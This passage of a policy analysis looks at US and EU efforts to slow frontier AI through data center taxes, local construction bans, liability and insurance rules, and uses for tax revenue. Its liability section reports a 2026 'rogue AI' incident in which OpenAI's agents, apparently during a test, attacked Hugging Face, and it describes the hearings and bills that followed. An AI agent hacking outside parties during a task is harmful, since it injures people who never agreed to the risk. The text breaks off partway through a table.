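Wyden's proposal could be the strongest of the seven or one of the weakest, depending on the tax rate. His August white paper suggested a rate in the low single digits. Lautz and colleagues list the tax's exemptions, which include companies' own IT departments, small data centers and, for all but the largest companies, sites built before 2024. These exemptions don't necessarily make the tax less effective at slowing frontier AI, because the companies that train the largest models would still pay, and many businesses that would otherwise lobby against the tax are exempt. But the white paper didn't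 define "small", and companies could try to widen that exemption while Congress drafts the law.

### Why a tax break may go first

Akin expects Congress to remove tax breaks more readily than it imposes an excise tax, mainly because Republicans already support removing some of them. Moreno and Hawley have bills that overlap with the Democrats' proposals, and McDonald Rivet's bill has 32 Democratic cosponsors. Supporters can say they are ending a favor to the industry, and they don't have to agree on a tax rate. Tax authorities wouldn't need a new collection system, but they would have to decide which sites count as AI data centers. Warner's bill covers a data center if at least 20 percent of its use is for AI, but doesn't explain how to measure that share.

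Akin and Mayer Brown are law firms that advise companies, so they have a commercial reason to warn clients that a tax may be coming. But Akin's argument depends on which members have sponsored or cosponsored which bills, and anyone can check that.

The easiest measure to pass, Warner's bill to end bonus depreciation on chips, may also be one of the weakest. If a company buys $100 million of chips, bonus depreciation reduces its tax bill by $21 million at once, at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent. Without it, the company would deduct the price over several years. If it did so in five equal parts, it would save the same $21 million in installments of $4.2 million, which are worth about $18.1 million today if the company can earn 8 percent a year on its money. The bill would therefore cost the company $2.9 million, or about 3 percent of the price of the chips, and few companies racing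 for computing power would cancel an order over that.

Lautz and colleagues estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, with a range of $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion depending on how many data centers it covers. In the central estimate, the Treasury gains $6.9 billion in 2027 but loses money every year from 2034, because companies would then be claiming deductions that the bill had delayed. Congress could still use the $29.9 billion to balance a ten-year budget. If the losses continued after that decade, though, sponsors would need to pair the bill with other revenue to satisfy the Byrd rule.

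### Maine, New York and Texas

Maine offers the clearest support for the view that raising costs is easier than banning or pausing construction. In April 2026 Governor Janet Mills vetoed LD 307, which would have paused data center construction until November 2027, as MultiState reports. The same month she signed a law that raises data centers' costs by denying them state tax incentives. That law is mild, however, because it ends the state's contribution without charging data centers anything, and a developer with enough money can still build.

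New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, made the opposite choice in July, when she imposed a one-year moratorium on data centers above 50 megawatts by executive order. Some reports wrongly say that she signed a bill with a 20-megawatt threshold, which was still awaiting action at the time. The difference in thresholds matters a great deal to owners of medium-sized sites but hardly affects frontier AI, because the sites that train the largest models draw hundreds of megawatts. The one-year limit is a more serious weakness, because a developer can spend much of that year choosing land, designing the building and negotiating for power, then start construction soon after the moratorium ends.

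On June 30, Texas Governor Greg Abbott called for an end to the state's 20-year sales tax exemption for data centers, which he had signed into law in 2015. Only the legislature could end it, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026), but Abbott could impose a pause by order. On August 3 he stopped new data centers from connecting to the state's electric grid and ordered an audit of their power demand, environmental effects and tax breaks, as CNA's *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor’s race* describes. The grid operator was then tracking more than 400 gigawatts of proposed data centers, roughly enough to power the southern United States.

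On September 21 Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits to data center projects until the state finished its reviews. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause a scam and predicted he would end it right after the election. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Abbott's office told the agency on November 13, ten days after he lost, that the grid operator had gathered the information it needed. The agency was issuing permits again by November 16.

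The freeze on permits had lasted eight weeks. Large data centers take years to plan and build, so such a short delay in one state did little to slow AI development. Abbott's order shows that an executive can quickly stop construction and quickly allow it again. A law ending the tax break would have taken longer to pass, but restoring the break would have required another law.

### What was on the ballot in November

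Reports disagree on how many local measures voters decided on November 3. Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* counts 44, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counts 45, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* counts 47. The most reliable count is Ballotpedia's, given in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), which lists every type of measure and counts 41 that day, with voters favoring limits in 40. Voters had also decided six measures earlier in the year, which probably explains the total of 47. By mid-November, Ballotpedia's count for the whole year had reached 53, with voters favoring limits in 52, according to Akin.

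Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to include. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), for example, counts a rule that requires voters to approve new projects only if the rule was written to stop a data center.

| Result on November 3 | Measures |
|---|---|
| Voters approved a full ban | 5 |
| Voters approved a partial ban, such as a limit on size | 12 |
| Voters approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
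| Voters approved zoning rules or a requirement for voters' consent | 4 |
| Voters approved a non-binding statement against data centers | 2 |
| Voters approved financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 |
| Voters rejected a measure that favored data centers | 13 |
| Voters rejected a new review requirement | 1 |

Twenty of the 41 measures were prohibitions, and voters approved all of them. None was a tax. The closest was the vote in Perry, Ohio, where developers of very large data centers that want certain tax incentives must now give the community financial guarantees. In April voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, had approved a similar restraint on subsidies by 66 percent to 34, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The city now needs their consent to create a special tax district with a projected cost of $10 million or more. (Cities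 use such districts to pay for a project's roads and pipes out of the extra property tax it will generate.)

Most towns can change their zoning but can't create a new kind of tax without permission from the state, so opponents of a local data center turned to zoning. The votes can't show that people prefer a ban to a tax, because nobody offered them a tax.

The line between full and partial bans is also less clear than the table shows. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five outright bans in Ohio, while Ballotpedia lists three. One of Trapnell's five is in Upper Sandusky, where a leader of the campaign said the measure applied only above 25 megawatts. Ohio towns often chose that limit, which allows ordinary data centers but blocks the largest ones, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. The limit therefore has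 practically the same effect on frontier AI as a full ban.

Voters had local reasons for these decisions. In June, 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, chose to ban data centers after a campaign about air quality, drinking water, public health and the price of electricity and water (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). An organizer in Florida told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door (*Midterm rout for data centers*, 2026). Angela Huffman, who led opposition in Upper Sandusky, says she doesn't oppose artificial intelligence or development in general.

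Someone with Huffman's views may see no reason to support a pause on frontier training, because that training would happen out of sight and wouldn't raise her electricity bill. Amazon can still build the data center it planned for Sunbury, Ohio, in another town. The tax bills in Congress are no better a test, because their sponsors mainly want to protect jobs, recover the cost of subsidies or raise revenue, and most of the proposed rates are low. A compute tax heavy enough to delay the next generation of models would meet stronger opposition than Casar's 3 percent tax, and it is unclear how many of his supporters would still want it.

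Some local bans are much harder to remove than Abbott's order because only another public vote can lift them. Monterey Park's ban has this protection. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes a ten-year ban in Kansas that has it too, on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A developer there might still avoid the ban by installing a cooling system that uses less water. Officials also have a reason to leave these bans alone, because they could lose their seats. In Piqua, Ohio, voters banned data centers and on the same day removed three city commissioners who had approved one for Meta, including the mayor.

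The industry lost 40 of 41 votes. Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to an opposition group cited by Mother Jones. The group has an interest in a high figure, but the losses would be remarkable even if the spending advantage were much smaller.

Construction bans will benefit some companies. State law often protects projects that already have their approvals, and The National Law Review reports early signs that existing data centers are becoming more valuable because they face less new competition and can charge higher rents. Buchanan and Tullock described the same effect for quotas. It may weaken the industry's opposition to local bans over time, since a company that already owns enough capacity benefits when towns turn away its competitors.

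### What the elections changed

In Congress, the elections helped data center taxes more than construction bans. Wyden will chair the Senate Finance Committee, which writes tax law, and he released his draft with the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. Suzan DelBene, a senior Democrat on the House tax committee, has cosponsored McDonald Rivet's bill. Terri Sewell, another senior member of that committee, has cosponsored the House version of the moratorium, but the moratorium has no comparable backing from the leadership.

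House Democrats are also considering a select committee on AI, and Mayer Brown expects Lieu, the cosponsor of the Kill Switch Act, to lead it. Lieu wants the power to stop a dangerous model, but he says that the United States must keep building data centers and that local bans would push them abroad. A Congress with members like Lieu in charge could pass a conditional shutdown power or a modest tax and still reject a moratorium. Even if Congress passed a moratorium, Trump's veto would probably stop it.

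In the states, the elections helped construction bans more. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, campaigned for a statewide moratorium. A proposed state constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts failed to qualify for the 2026 ballot. Conserve Ohio, the group behind many of the local measures, is working to put such an amendment to voters in 2027. It has also asked the legislature to pass a 12-month moratorium before the current session ends.

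Hinojosa wants a moratorium in Texas until the legislature, which meets in January, passes what she calls "real protections", according to Foxhall (2026), in *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*. She has also promised to end the sales tax exemption. She can probably order the moratorium herself, but ending the exemption requires the Texas Senate, which Republicans still control. If the senators end the exemption in return for her lifting the moratorium, Texas will have replaced a ban with a tax, and developers that can afford the tax will be able to build again.

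## Liability and insurance duties: what was enacted and what was removed

In 2024 California's legislature voted to make developers of the largest AI models liable for catastrophes caused by their carelessness. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, SB 1047. A year later he signed another bill by the same legislator, which left liability out. New York and the European Union also dropped or reduced what developers would have had to pay.

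| Measure | Early version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Penalties of 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, and 30% for repeat violations | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Fines up to $10 million; yearly outside audits from 2030 | Fines up to $1 million; no required audits |
| New York RAISE Act | Fines up to $10 million, then $30 million; no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million; no release ban |
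| EU AI Liability Directive | Strict liability and compulsory insurance, as the European Parliament asked in 2020 | A weaker proposal in 2022, withdrawn in 2025 |
| California SB 813 | Legal protection for developers that passed an outside check | Voluntary audits that a court may consider |

### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, so it was a negligence rule, not strict liability. Under the final text, the state's attorney general could sue a developer for damages and for a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. After a $1 billion training run, that penalty could reach $100 million, or $300 million for a repeat violation. Courts could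 also disregard corporate shells that a developer had set up to avoid paying, a tactic Avi-Yonah expects.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, weakened it before the final vote. In July 2024 Anthropic asked him to drop penalties for developers whose models had not yet harmed anyone. In August he limited the penalties to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and removed a planned state agency for frontier models from the bill.

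The concessions did not end the opposition. The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator and the trade group Chamber of Progress were among those who said that liability would stifle small companies, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, though few small companies spend $100 million on a training run. Newsom instead said he vetoed the bill because it applied stringent standards to basic AI functions, according to United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. The veto therefore doesn't prove that liability caused the bill to fail, but Wiener acted as though it had. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that when he announced amendments to SB 53 in 2025, he ended one message with "No liability".

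SB 53 then lost some of the measures it contained in place of liability. A California Assembly committee's analysis describes a version that required yearly third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require these audits. It also cut the fine for "catastrophic" incidents from $10 million to $1 million, let companies redact trade secrets and dropped the requirement to report code theft, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

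Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the technology industry lobbied before these cuts. According to Transformer, companies had complained about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, mostly in private to Wiener's office. The companies got what they wanted at least on trade secrets.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is small for the companies it covers. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualized revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, and a company earning at that rate takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level above which SB 53's heaviest duties apply, the fine is 0.2 percent of revenue. The attorney general can fine a company for each violation, so the total could be higher. But SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million, before any damages,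 for a first violation after a $1 billion training run.

New York's legislature initially went further. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have prohibited companies from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition, cut the fines by nine-tenths and brought the law close to SB 53. Seven months after signing the weakened law, she paused the construction of large data centers by executive order. Since she had weakened both the financial penalties and the prohibition in the AI safety law, the choice between the two can't explain why she was tougher on data centers than on AI models.

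Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also relies on disclosure, incident reporting and audits.

### Europe kept liability for defective products

The European Union came closest to combining liability with compulsory insurance. In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to propose making operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance. Parliament's text capped compensation for death or injury at €2 million, so the insurance would have cost a large developer very little.

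The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 would have helped injured people prove their cases. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If the company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The proposal did not include strict liability or an insurance requirement, and only promised to review both later. Industry associations asked the Commission to withdraw even this limited proposal. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

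But the EU had already enacted a different liability law, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defects. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective, and businesses can't claim their own losses. So the directive would not make a developer pay for most of the damage from, say, an attack that shut down a banking system.

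This directive is stricter than anything California or New York has enacted for frontier developers. It probably passed in part because it updated a 1985 law covering all kinds of manufacturers, so AI companies would have had to argue for an exemption that carmakers and toymakers don't have.

### SB 813 and the price of an audit

SB 813 lost a provision that would have protected developers, unlike most of these bills, which lost provisions that developers disliked. State Senator Jerry McNerney's original bill would have let private organizations certify AI models and given certified developers an advantage in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The version Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*,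 so a judge may count the audit in the developer's favor but doesn't have to.

The two laws don't require developers to buy an audit. The compulsory rules are in the companion law, AB 1405, and apply to auditors, who must register with the state, stay independent of the companies they examine and keep their reports for ten years. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said California couldn't let the industry "grade its own homework", but developers can still choose to assess themselves (quoted in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

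Nine days later Newsom ordered state officials to consider stronger measures and report by November 16. Mondaq lists auditors stationed inside frontier companies, outside checks of the companies' risk assessments and a "kill switch" that the government could verify, but no larger fines or new rights to sue.

### What disclosure costs a developer

Disclosure laws raise companies' costs but give them little reason to slow down. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue hires 40 people at $500,000 a year each to write its safety reports and deal with regulators. That costs $20 million a year, or 0.1 percent of revenue. The company pays about the same whether it trains one large model or five, whereas under a compute tax it would pay more for every training run.

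SB 53 also delays releases very little. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before releasing a frontier model and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Staff can write the transparency report while engineers finish testing, and filing an incident report doesn't require the company to stop anything.

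A yearly audit would have cost more, but it would have checked whether the company followed its own safety protocols, not whether it could release a particular model. If a law required an auditor's approval before release, a shortage of auditors could delay every new model. But such a law would be a licensing system, and companies would oppose it as one.

A disclosure law could still raise developers' expected damages if courts come to use the documents it requires, even though its sponsor promised no liability. An injured person can hold a company to its published safety framework, and a jury can treat a broken promise as evidence of carelessness. An incident report can show that the company already knew about a danger, but California exempts these reports from public records requests, so an injured person would usually have to obtain them through a lawsuit.

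### Where California did enact liability

California's lawmakers were much more willing to make companies pay when the victims were children. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes more than ten child safety bills that Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, the day after he signed SB 813. One, Adam's Law, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots and exposes operators that don't comply to significant civil liability. Another sets penalties of up to $1 million per child for social media companies that negligently harm children.

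A third bill, which became law on the same day as the liability rules, puts a four-year moratorium on companies making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16. Both kinds of measure passed because the harm was familiar and parents could describe it to legislators. Sponsors of frontier AI bills mostly have to describe harms that haven't happened yet, whatever kind of measure they propose. Neither the toy moratorium nor the chatbot law would do much to slow the training of larger models.

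### Congress returns to liability

National proposals in 2025 and 2026 went further than the state laws. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products so that people could sue over harm the systems cause. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), from Hawley's office, compares the bill to the law on defective toys. Developers could face strict liability, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A business that only used the system could ask a court to dismiss it from the case if the developer was available and solvent.

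Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 also included strict liability for physical, financial and psychological harm. Advanced developers that skipped compulsory federal evaluations would owe at least $1 million a day (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). Over a year, that would come to at least $365 million, whereas the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million.

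But Blackburn's draft ran to nearly 300 pages and also covered copyright, political bias, child safety and the repeal of Section 230, the law that protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. Each subject has its own opponents. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when Stone wrote about it on March 24.

In September Senate leaders were negotiating a bill that was weaker on liability but stronger on prohibition. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers would have a "duty of care" to design their most advanced products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026), but Reuters could not determine what would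 count as reasonable. The government could also block unsafe models, and states would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks. Neither report describes a right for injured people to sue, and without one the duty would cost a developer little more than the precautions themselves.

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Senator Ted Cruz told Everett and Gold that a committee could take up the bill only between the November election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Trump had already suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

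The next day Hawley led a Senate hearing on the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* (Grande, 2026). *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Hawley pushed for strict liability and compared AI companies to makers of faulty products. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

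The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy announced on October 1, is much narrower than that comparison suggests because it covers only hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing, so liability depends on carelessness. The bill also includes criminal penalties, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison, which a very rich company can't treat as a business expense. Attorneys general could also sue to stop developers and operators from committing hacking offenses, so the bill could restrain conduct as well as charge for damage.

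On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of her CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters because the people an AI agent harms often have no contract with the company that built it. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer in OpenAI's test.

Congress had not enacted an AI liability law when Democrats won both houses in November. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), proposals for the new Congress include the Hawley-Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act, but divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats will need four Republicans to end a filibuster. Hawley could be one of them, but his position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according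 to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

Liability rules also have some support from business. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for both AI liability rules and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The group therefore did not see liability as a substitute for prohibition.

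### Liability without a new law

These failures matter less for liability than they would for a ban, because people can already sue AI developers for negligence under the common law, which judges develop case by case. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide, and in 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product liability claim proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court decided whether a chatbot is a product. Even so, the ruling gave other families an argument they could use in court without a new statute.

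Because common-law liability already exists, its opponents are the ones who would have to pass a federal bill to remove it. The filibuster is an obstacle to a pause, but it helps supporters of liability, because 41 senators can block such a bill. Supporters can also point out that lawsuits need no new agency and no public money beyond the ordinary cost of running the courts. Hawley can defend liability to conservatives as an old principle of personal responsibility, an argument that is harder to make for a ban on research.

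In August 2026 one of the largest social media companies agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle with 47 states, Washington, D.C., and U.S. territories over harm to young users, Mondaq reports. The maximum payment is more than 17,000 times SB 53's maximum fine. But the settlement came after children had been using social media for well over a decade, while the company kept growing, and frontier AI could change beyond recognition in much less time.

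Common law also leaves gaps that a statute could fill. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales when an AI agent disables a payment network. Several companies may share responsibility for one accident, and the injured person may be unable to tell whose model or instructions caused it. Contracts can also change who pays. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. An injured outsider can still sue the provider despite such a clause, but the clause can shift losses to the customer, which gives the provider less reason to be careful. Blackburn's draft would bar enforcement of clauses that unreasonably limit liability.

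### Harm too large to pay for

Liability can slow a company before anyone is hurt, but only if the company expects to pay later. Hawley predicted at his hearing that liable companies would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train their models, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He is probably right about ordinary accidents, but the incentive fails for the worst harms because a company can't lose more than it has.

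Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is about to release a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company can pay at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss from lawsuits is only $500 million. A year of further testing would eliminate the danger at a cost of $1 billion. The testing would prevent $10 billion in expected harm but save the company only $500 million, so a purely profit-seeking company would release the model without it. Strict liability, which removes the need to prove fault, doesn't change this because the company still can't pay more than it is worth. If the catastrophe killed nearly everyone, the company's expected loss from lawsuits would be even lower because nobody would be left to sue.

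Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this in 2024. Courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that companies pay for the large risk while they still can. In the example, the company escapes $9.5 billion of the expected harm. If the same fault had a one in ten chance of first causing a small accident, a court would have to add $95 billion to the damages for that accident to make up the difference. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards should be ten or more times the actual damages. For an accident that did $100 million in damage, that usually means less than $1 billion. Weil's method would therefore recover about a hundredth of what the example requires, unless courts relaxed the limit.

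### Giving up liability in exchange for other rules

Companies fear open-ended lawsuits, so they have a reason to accept other rules in return for legal protection. The original SB 813 offered this exchange, as did the Illinois shield that OpenAI supported. The exchange is risky for someone who wants AI slowed, because the protection can remove billions of dollars in possible damages while the rule companies accept in return may require only a published report.

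Overriding state law can have a similar effect. The Senate negotiators considered doing so alongside their duty of care, and Anthropic's draft bill would also override certain state laws, though the company wrote in June that states should keep full authority unless there is a strong federal law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. How much is lost depends on the details. Blackburn's draft, for example, would preserve the common law.

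Sponsors can also change a bill's terms after introducing it. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding new obligations on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November Trahan announced a version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. She announced this after the election had strengthened her party, when she had less need to offer companies a concession.

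### Insurance as the reply

Advocates of liability often propose compulsory insurance to cover claims that a developer can't pay. It could also reward caution, because an insurer has a reason to charge less for a safer model.

Insurance increases the amount of harm that can be compensated, but not nearly enough for the worst cases. If the developer in the example had to buy $50 billion of cover against its one in 1,000 risk, a premium equal to the expected claim would be $50 million. The policy would cover half a percent of the $10 trillion in harm. The capital of all the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, is well under $1 trillion, so no mandate could cover the full amount.

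Insurers may not want even the smaller risks. In late 2025 several, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. If a legislature required $50 billion of cover, therefore, insurers might all refuse to sell it, which would turn the mandate into a ban. Companies would argue for a lower figure. At $100 million of cover, even a 5 percent premium would be $5 million a year, less than the 40 compliance staff in the earlier example would cost.

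In the 1950s, US insurers would cover only a small part of the damage from a possible reactor accident, and utilities were unwilling to build reactors without protection from larger claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to carry insurance but capped their liability. Operators now carry about $500 million of cover for each site and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Congress passed the law to get reactors built, and it helped. An AI insurance mandate with a similar cap could make investors more willing to pay for large training runs.

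Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires frontier developers to carry insurance, and no such mandate is well known elsewhere. The clearest example of a legislature asking for one is still the European Parliament's 2020 request, which covered high-risk uses of AI in general. A bill aimed at frontier developers would have to specify which harms to insure, how much cover to require and what happens if no insurer offers it. A sponsor who wants the mandate to slow development without stopping it could let developers pay into a public fund when private cover is unavailable. The payment could rise with the size of the training run, which would make it very close to a compute tax.

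## Deciding where the revenue goes

Sponsors of AI taxes have so far promised the revenue mainly to workers and households. No AI tax bill in Congress appears to reserve revenue for AI safety research (research on keeping AI systems under human control and preventing them from causing serious harm).

### What sponsors have promised

Casar's bill is the most specific about spending. All the revenue from his tax would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would pay for jobs in 17 areas including child care, housing and local news, according to PolicyRisk. The jobs would have to be full-time, with health coverage comparable to federal employees' and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Thomson Reuters lists scientific research among the areas, so a nonprofit AI safety laboratory could perhaps apply for a grant, but it would compete with schools and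 child care centers.

Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to send people money from an AI sovereign wealth fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year, or $350 billion, would give everyone in America more than $1,000. But the bill, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, doesn't guarantee those payments. It authorizes Congress to spend that 5 percent on direct payments, health care, education, housing and a healthy environment, but Congress would choose how much to spend on each and could spend nothing. The bill also says that no payment may require the fund to sell its shares, so the cash would have to come mainly from dividends, which fast-growing technology companies often don't pay.

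After the initial charge, the equity tax would apply again whenever a company issued new shares. The company would have to give the fund an equal number, so paying for a training run by selling shares would become more expensive.

Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, also wants the revenue from an AI tax to go directly to people instead of into the general budget, according to PYMNTS. Senator Elizabeth Warren would spend it on public services. *Warren for TIME* (2026), published by her office, lists universal health care, free education, a jobs guarantee and better unemployment insurance. She would pay for them with a tax on data centers' energy and higher taxes on corporations and wealth. The energy tax alone would not raise enough. Salinas expects her own tax on data centers' electricity to raise $1.76 billion a year, about $5 per American, and would let the government spend it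 on public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste sites and infrastructure.

Senator Warner has proposed a fund for workers too. The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would pay for retraining and for grants to employers that keep or redeploy their staff. Workers would not have to prove that AI was the main reason they lost a job, which would often be impossible. Wyden's white paper gave priority to people harmed by AI's effects on the economy but asked the public for other suggestions.

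Faivre and Cen argue for spending the money on regulators. Congress provided up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates frontier models. A dedicated tax would make such an office less dependent on each year's budget. Faivre and Cen point to the Food and Drug Administration, which pays for tobacco regulation with fees on tobacco companies. For someone who wants AI slowed, funding regulators has an advantage over spending the money on jobs or dividends, because a government can't enforce a limit on training runs without people who know how to check them.

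The proposals to spend the revenue on safety research come from essays, not bills. *Data Taxation* suggests a tax to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence, with the proceeds going to redistribution and safety research. *Reducing profit motivations in AI development* proposes using new AI taxes to fund nonprofit research on safety and on safe but useful tools.

More detailed proposals would give companies a tax credit instead. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a 25 percent credit for spending on AI security research. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it had the year before and publish its findings. Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* also favors a credit for safety research. With a credit, companies choose the research and the government collects less tax, so frontier development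 does not become more expensive.

A fund attached to an AI safety law can easily end up paying for something other than safety. For example, the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025) would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. It would also create a trust fund, but no tax to fill it. The money would go to companies that develop or use AI, AI entrepreneurship programs and general AI research, which would, if anything, speed AI up.

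### Why a stated purpose may win votes

Earmarking lets voters who distrust the government check whether it spends the revenue as promised. It may also win over people who doubt that a compute tax would slow a very rich developer, because the tax could fund safety research even if the developer kept training models.

Earmarking can also win a tax more supporters. The grants in Rep. Greg Casar's bill could go to states, cities, unions, nonprofits and schools, and his office lists two large unions among the bill's supporters, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees. The unions might have backed a tax on AI companies anyway, but they have more reason to campaign for one that would fund their members' kind of work.

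Most of the evidence that earmarking raises support comes from environmental taxes. In *Do You Not Like Pigou, or Do You Not Understand Him?*, Kallbekken, Kroll and Cherry (2011) had people trade in a laboratory market where each purchase imposed costs on other participants, then vote on whether to tax the purchases. The researchers varied who would receive the revenue and whether they called the charge a tax or a fee, and both affected support. But participants could trust the experimenter to pay out the revenue as promised, so the experiment can't test whether earmarking raises support by easing distrust of government, which is one of the main reasons it might matter.

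Sælen and Kallbekken (2011) came closer to a real vote in *A Choice Experiment on Fuel Taxation and Earmarking in Norway*, which asked Norwegians to choose between packages that combined a level of fuel tax with a use for the revenue. Most people opposed a higher tax when the use was unspecified, but an increase of up to about 15 percent could win a majority if the money went to environmental measures. That is a large effect, since earmarking the revenue costs drivers nothing extra. However, respondents were answering a survey, and no oil company was advertising against the packages.

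### Three votes in Washington State

Voters in Washington State have decided three times on putting a price on carbon emissions, and the money went somewhere different each time.

| Vote | Use of the revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2016: create a carbon tax | Cuts in sales and business taxes; rebates for low-income workers | 41% in favor |
| 2018: create a carbon fee | Clean energy, forests, water and affected communities | 43% in favor |
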